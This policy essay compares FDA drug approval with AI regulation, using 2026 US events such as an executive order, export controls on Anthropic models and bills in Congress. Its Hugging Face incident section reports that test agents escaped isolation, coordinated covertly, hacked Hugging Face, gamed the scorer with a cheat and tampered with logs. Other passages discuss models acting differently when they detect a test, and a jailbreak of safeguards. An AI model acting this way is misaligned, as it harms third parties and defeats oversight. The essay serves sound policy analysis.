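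| Choose a measure | Survival, agreed with the FDA beforehand | Scores on set tasks, and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour |
| Make a comparison | Random assignment to the pill or a placebo | Usually an older model or a pass mark |
| Stop expectations from affecting results | Patients don't know which pill they have | Testers try to make the test look like real use |
| Apply the results | Patients with the same disease | Uses that nobody has listed |

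Suppose the pill cuts deaths from ten in a hundred to eight. The company needs about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance. Because chance decides who gets the pill, the groups should be similar in age, in how ill they are, and in things nobody thought to measure. If the gap in deaths is too large to be luck, the pill caused it.

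Researchers could test some uses of AI in randomised trials, as they do drugs, for example by giving an AI model to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals. But these trials can't measure harms that spread to the hospitals without the model. If the model caused a national power cut, both groups would lose power, so comparing them wouldn't reveal that the model was responsible.

Developers depend on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Red teaming can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it never will. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute also objects that companies usually choose the measures themselves, reveal little about the process and look only for faults, so red teaming doesn't establish whether the product works.

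A pill also can't react to being in a trial, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use. Good test results would then be much less informative. Suppose Heron makes no escape in 300 attempts, which would normally give 95% confidence that its escape rate is below 1%. If it recognises nine out of ten attempts as tests, and never escapes when it does, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Thirty attempts without an escape can't rule out a rate of 9%, and the testers wouldn't know which 30 to count.

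### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well several of the company's models could hack. The main model involved was a research system that OpenAI never meant to release, with fewer safeguards than the company's products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and, while looking for answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

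In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. There were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the company says some tasks may have no known solution. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

A regulator who saw only the scores from a test like this would learn very little about what the model could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The investigators found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. A pass could therefore mean that an agent had cheated, and a failure could mean that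 the task was impossible.

The agents also misunderstood the scoring. Some had read the published description of the test, which requires an agent to find the answer by the intended method. OpenAI's internal version didn't check the method, so the extra work gained them nothing. These agents behaved worse because they were trying to satisfy the scorer. A regulator would therefore have to worry that a test can produce dangerous behaviour, as well as that a model may hide it by behaving well when it detects a test.

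A licence required only for release would not have covered any of this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is OpenAI's judgment of its own safeguards, but if it is right, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been after release.

The FDA's review of clinical trials is a better precedent for regulating dangerous AI tests than its approval of drugs for sale. The FDA and a review board check the plan for a trial before it starts because the trial can hurt the volunteers. A test of an AI's hacking ability can also hurt people, including those who never agreed to take part. Before such a test begins, a regulator could require the developer to show how it will isolate the model.

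A good plan might not have been enough, since OpenAI's plan called for keeping the agents off the internet. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A duty to report incidents would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had recognised that one had occurred.

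The outside inquiry also shows the limits of voluntary access. METR's report of the same name (2026) says three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. An agent had left the first message for other agents in May, before that period. FDA inspectors don't have to accept such a limit from a drug company when they examine a trial.

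### Evidence that a product works

The AI Now Institute brought together lawyers, doctors, computer scientists and former officials to discuss what AI policy could learn from the FDA. Many concluded that AI doesn't need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". They thought the FDA's approach fits finished products best, because someone can test whether a tool for reading X-rays, for example, works as claimed. It may be impossible to list a general-purpose model's harms in advance, and the institute suggests that financial regulation could be a better guide. This counts against the part of Stein and Dunlop's plan in which a central body reviews the models themselves.

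The institute would borrow the efficacy requirement, the part of drug law that economists attack most. It argues that nobody can decide whether an AI product's benefits outweigh its harms without evidence of the benefits, and that policymakers have concentrated on the harms. A company selling software that screens job applicants, for example, might have to show that the software picks better workers. The employer buys the software, but the applicants suffer from any mistakes it makes and may not know it exists. They can't take their business elsewhere, as a dissatisfied patient sometimes can.

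An efficacy requirement would mainly keep out AI products that don't work. Some products might not pass, because researchers often fail to reproduce published results in machine learning. But the requirement would do little to prevent extinction or large-scale attacks, because the models people fear most are extremely capable and would probably pass easily.

AI Now puts more weight on what regulators can make companies reveal. It extends Kapczynski's argument about drug trials to AI, where developers have little reason to explain how their systems work. Drug companies must give the FDA large amounts of internal material, and the agency publishes some of it along with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. AI Now thinks similar record-keeping would be a big improvement for AI. Such record-keeping doesn't require the regulator to know in advance which models are dangerous.

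A LessWrong reader found it strange that the institute drew lessons from the FDA without asking whether the agency does more harm than good. The institute criticises the FDA for hindering competition and being close to industry, but it doesn't count the patients who die waiting for drugs. Another reader argued that the FDA guards against the risks it has planned for and reacts badly to any others. This reader's examples were the opioid epidemic and Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs whose false data a whistleblower exposed.

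Ranbaxy is the stronger example. A drug review depends on honest data, and an agency organised around reading applications can be slow to respond when someone inside a company reports that the data are false. An AI regulator would rely on developers' records in the same way. The opioid case is less clear because doctors had known for centuries that opioids are addictive, so the FDA misjudged a familiar danger rather than overlooking an unknown one. Either failure would be likely with AI, where so few dangers are familiar.

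### Which FDA reforms would carry over to AI?

Critics of the FDA have had decades to work out how to speed up drug approval, and an AI agency could adopt some of their reforms from the start.

Deadlines are the easiest part of drug approval to copy, though they would have to be much shorter than the FDA's because models go out of date quickly. But a deadline only limits how long officials spend on the evidence, which doesn't help if the test they need hasn't been invented. Legislators would also have to decide what happens when the deadline passes. If a missed deadline counts as approval, as it did for drugs after 1938, a model will be allowed onto the market when the regulator can't work out whether it is dangerous.

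The FDA accepted deadlines in return for fees from companies, and the same arrangement would be riskier for AI. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that these fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to use the money. An AI agency would depend on fees from far fewer companies. It might also have to rent computers for its tests from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose own AI products it would be regulating.

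Accepting foreign reviews would save work, since a developer can offer the same model in every country. For ordinary faults, such as bad medical advice, one careful review could serve several countries as well as it does for drugs. But for catastrophic risks, accepting foreign reviews would let the most careless regulator in the group decide for everyone. Carpenter and Ezell see another drawback in making all countries follow the same rules, because regulators learn from one another's experiments.

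Provisional approval depends on finding an early sign, such as tumour shrinkage in cancer trials, that predicts the outcome people care about. Carpenter wonders whether jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) could serve as a similar sign for AI. He cites researchers whose program often jailbroke models in fewer than 20 attempts. Jailbreaks are easy to measure, but nobody can check how well they predict catastrophe without a record of catastrophes.

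Companies also tend to neglect the follow-up studies they promised once their drugs are approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study which found that the makers of drugs approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 26 of 85 research commitments five years later. Carpenter's draft adds that for drugs approved from 2013 to 2016, more than seven in ten commitments and reports were late by the end of 2020. An AI agency could avoid this by giving licences that expire unless the developer delivers the promised evidence, at least for models that people can't download.

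Monitoring after release could work better for some AI models than it does for drugs. A drug company rarely sees what happens to its patients, while a developer that runs a model on its own computers can record everything the model does. But AI Now expects faults to be hard to trace, because one product may combine parts from several companies. There is also no AI equivalent of the health records that the FDA can search for signs of harm.

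METR wants outsiders to trace some of these faults by studying why a model misbehaved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In the most thorough cases, researchers would remove parts of the data and measure how the model's behaviour changed. This is closer to an experiment than anything doctors can do after a patient dies from a drug, because researchers can retrain a model and run it again.

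## How close has the United States come to approving models before release?

No American law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. But in June 2026, a government order took one leading model off the market for almost three weeks, and officials asked the maker of another to limit its launch. Both happened within four weeks of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI.

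### Hassett's remark and the June executive order

Donald Trump's administration came into office opposed to AI licensing. It began to reconsider because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had held it back from wide release. On 4 May The New York Times reported that the White House might set up a group of officials and executives to plan how the government could examine new models before release. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), one option put the National Security Agency and two other security offices in charge, but a bad review would not necessarily stop a release. Hatheway objected that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight.

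The Commerce Department already had a small testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 5 May it announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said it had completed over 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand it, very little for an office that might have to judge every frontier model.

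On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (quoted in full in Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon praised Trump for empowering "innovators, not bureaucracy", which *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* interpreted as a quiet retreat from Hassett's remark.

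Hassett had described something much stricter than the order the White House was drafting. The leaked draft asked developers to give the government 90 days' access to their most capable models before launch, but they could refuse, and a clause ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, because he thought the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening.

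Görgen thinks the choice of tester makes the plan differ from the FDA's system more than the cancellation does. The FDA is a civilian agency that publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. The draft gave the testing to the NSA, which works in secret and exists to protect the United States, so it might study a dangerous ability without telling the public.

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, points out that the new version cut the 90 days to 30. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives instructions to government agencies and none to AI developers. Within 60 days the agencies had to create a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the NSA would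 decide which ones were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could:

- ask whether a model it was building would count;
- give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it;
- help to choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of services such as power and banking.

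The order also directed agencies to improve their own computer security, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

This has little in common with drug approval. The test covers only hacking, so a model's ability to help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control would not count. The order sets no pass mark and the review doesn't end in a decision, so a developer whose model turned out to be extremely dangerous could still release it without breaking the order.

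Sacks welcomed the order and rejected the idea that it could grow into an "FDA for AI", since it "expressly forbids" new licensing, as NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported. That overstates the clause, which only prevents anyone from using that section of the order to justify a compulsory licence. The government keeps its powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

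### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the restricted-access version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality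 in real time.

Lutnick relied on two export rules. One, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of the rules unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

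The stated reason was the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details. Officials had told the company only verbally about a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

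Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the danger down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Anthropic also argued, without relying on its own account of the flaws, that every safeguard in the industry fails against some narrow trick, so a rule that withdrew any model with such a weakness would stop nearly all releases.

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, 19 days after the order. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to detect and correct security risks, among other things. The company also added classifiers, programs that recognise and block risky requests, and warned that these would send some ordinary coding tasks to an older model. It promised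 to give the government access to future models before release.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that nobody explained which of these changes persuaded the officials. Less than a month after the White House insisted it was not setting up an approval system, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

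### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

The government didn't use formal legal power to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown reports that an AI developer, which the firm doesn't name, announced on 26 June that it had shown its new models to the government. The developer was giving them first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and had shared the partners' names with officials. This matches what Londoño reports about GPT-5.6. The developer called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future releases, and it expected wider access within weeks. Londoño wrote on 17 July as if the model were already generally available, which would mean the limited stage lasted three weeks at most.

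A company can legally refuse a request, but OpenAI had reason to doubt that it could do so safely, because a rival had just lost its best model overnight.

### Is informal vetting worse than an FDA for AI?

Londoño, of the free-market Cato Institute, would prefer even FDA-style approval to what happened in June. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what made these models too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough. A formal regulator has to give public reasons, let companies appeal, and stay within powers that Congress has defined. Anthropic instead had to bargain in private over a penalty that nobody in the industry had expected. Londoño calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" because he expects the government to retaliate against companies that don't volunteer their models for testing.

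Londoño's best point is the missing standard. Fable 5 is a poor example of retaliation for refusing tests, because Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch working with the government to test the model's safeguards. If that is right, cooperating didn't protect the company, which makes it even harder for developers to plan. The administration had another dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Londoño's fear of political punishment is therefore reasonable, although no public evidence shows that this dispute caused the order.

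He is too generous to the FDA. He says its process guarantees technical decisions, but he also says the agency can order extra reviews of drugs for political reasons. Even so, a drug company can argue that it has met a published requirement, and Anthropic had no comparable requirement to cite.

The executive order would not have created a public standard even if everything had gone as planned, because its test is classified. Some secrecy makes sense, since publishing a hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish the level of danger it won't accept.

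The administration has hardly answered this criticism. Sacks commented before the Fable order, so he could not have been explaining why export law was an acceptable substitute for a licence. In his letter, Lutnick stated a risk but set no threshold. The Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters' questions about its legal authority or to Fox Business's request for comment on the lifting of the controls. According to a Fox Business headline, the administration blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", but other companies can't tell from that accusation what they should do.

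### Did the predicted delays happen?

Critics of Hassett's idea had warned in May of long and costly delays. The two June delays lasted about three weeks each, far less than the FDA's ten-month target for reviewing a standard drug. In the earlier hospital-infection example, a three-month wait for a better model led to 250 extra deaths. At that rate, a 19-day delay would lead to about 50.

Three weeks is probably a bad guide to how long a permanent system would take. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. A small developer waiting its turn at a busy agency could not expect that much contact. Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days before the government acted, so its case resembles a drug recall more than a review before sale.

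Counting only the 19 days also leaves out a lasting harm to customers. Fable 5 came back with stricter classifiers, which sent some harmless coding requests to a weaker model even after 1 July. Economists similarly underestimate the harm from drug regulation if they count only the months before a drug's approval and the FDA then restricts its use too tightly.

We also can't tell whether these delays were wrongful. Losing Fable 5 for 19 days was a small loss if a foreign intelligence service was about to use the bypass for a serious attack, but the order achieved very little if Anthropic described the bypass accurately. The government hasn't published an evaluation that would settle this, and if the order did prevent an attack, there would be no attack to point to as evidence.

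The speed of the reversal is more informative. Fable's users and the company knew exactly what they had lost, unlike most patients waiting for a drug, and they could put pressure on officials, as AIDS patients did in the 1980s. Only a few partners had used GPT-5.6, so its future customers had much less to complain about. A licence would mostly delay models the public had never tried, and for those the critics' worry about invisible losses is more serious than the Fable case suggests.

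Fear of blame could also explain why officials who had reportedly approved Fable 5 turned against it within days, after another company reported a weakness. New information or the quarrel with Anthropic could explain the change too. Two cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### The plans before Congress

By September, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating an AI bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the terms Reuters reported, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that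 the senators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power to give the government.

Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to make companies prove they had taken reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign such a bill.

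*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the negotiations were at a standstill. The same day, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so it gives nobody the power to block a model.

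Two days later Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released the plan closest to drug law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes two permissions. An AI company would need a federal charter to operate, much as a national bank does, and would have to renew it every ten years. Congress would decide on companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would decide on the rest. The developer of any high-risk system would also have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government testing facility and get federal approval before release. Inspectors could later order an emergency shutdown.

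Jayapal's framework covers much more than safety. It would put union representatives on company boards, bar AI companies from owning search engines or social media, and tax certain uses of data. It doesn't define "AI company". The vote in Congress would also create the political danger that worries Londoño, because a company would have to stay on good terms with a majority of legislators.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The draft would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*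 reported that developers could pay these evaluators themselves, provided the fee didn't depend on the findings.

The power to block is narrow. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

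| Plan | Who could block a model? | On what evidence? | Who must prove what? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Nobody | Classified test of hacking ability | No burden on anyone | Signed |
| Senate draft, September | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not settled; may include company records and government audits | Developer may have to prove reasonable care; burden in court not settled | Talks stalled in late September |
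| Jayapal's framework, October | The federal government, by withholding approval | Tests in government facilities | Developer must prove a high-risk system safe | Not yet a bill in late November |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk above the set level | Government must prove danger | Private draft in early November |

### Who loses when the evidence is missing?

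The 1906 drug law put the burden of proof on the government, while the 1962 law puts it on the company. Jayapal's framework follows the 1962 law, and so does Hinton's proposal that developers convince an independent authority. Anthropic's draft is closer to the 1906 law, because a model could go on sale without anyone's approval unless the government won in court. Unlike the 1906 law, though, it would make companies test their products and disclose what they find.

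The burden of proof matters so much because tests of frontier models often can't settle whether a model is safe. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, fails to escape in 300 attempts. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have no evidence to show a judge, and Heron would go on sale. Under Jayapal's framework, an official could refuse approval on the same result, because 300 attempts can't rule out an escape rate of one in 200.

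Anthropic's threshold would also have made the June order much harder to impose. Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge that the bypass threatened imminent, large-scale harm, and he would probably have failed if the company was right that the flaws were few and minor. Anthropic had said in June that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. Its draft provides such a process, but it also protects Anthropic from orders like the one in June.

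Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other leading developers had. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer. The newspaper accuses Anthropic of contradicting itself because the draft would override some state laws, while the company had said in June that states should keep their powers "absent a strong federal law". These positions conflict only if the draft is too weak to count as strong federal law.

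### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice.

The election result hurts the September version of the Senate draft. Cruz had said that his committee could take it up only in the short session before the new Congress begins in January, when a Democrat would normally become chair. Democrats have mostly resisted overriding state laws, which is a difficulty for Anthropic's draft. Jayapal will be in the majority, but in late November she still had only a framework, not a bill.

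The FRONTIER Act has moved furthest since the vote. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Like any bill, it will expire if it hasn't passed by early January, and Trahan would then have to reintroduce it.

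A Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Democrats alone would be 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House.
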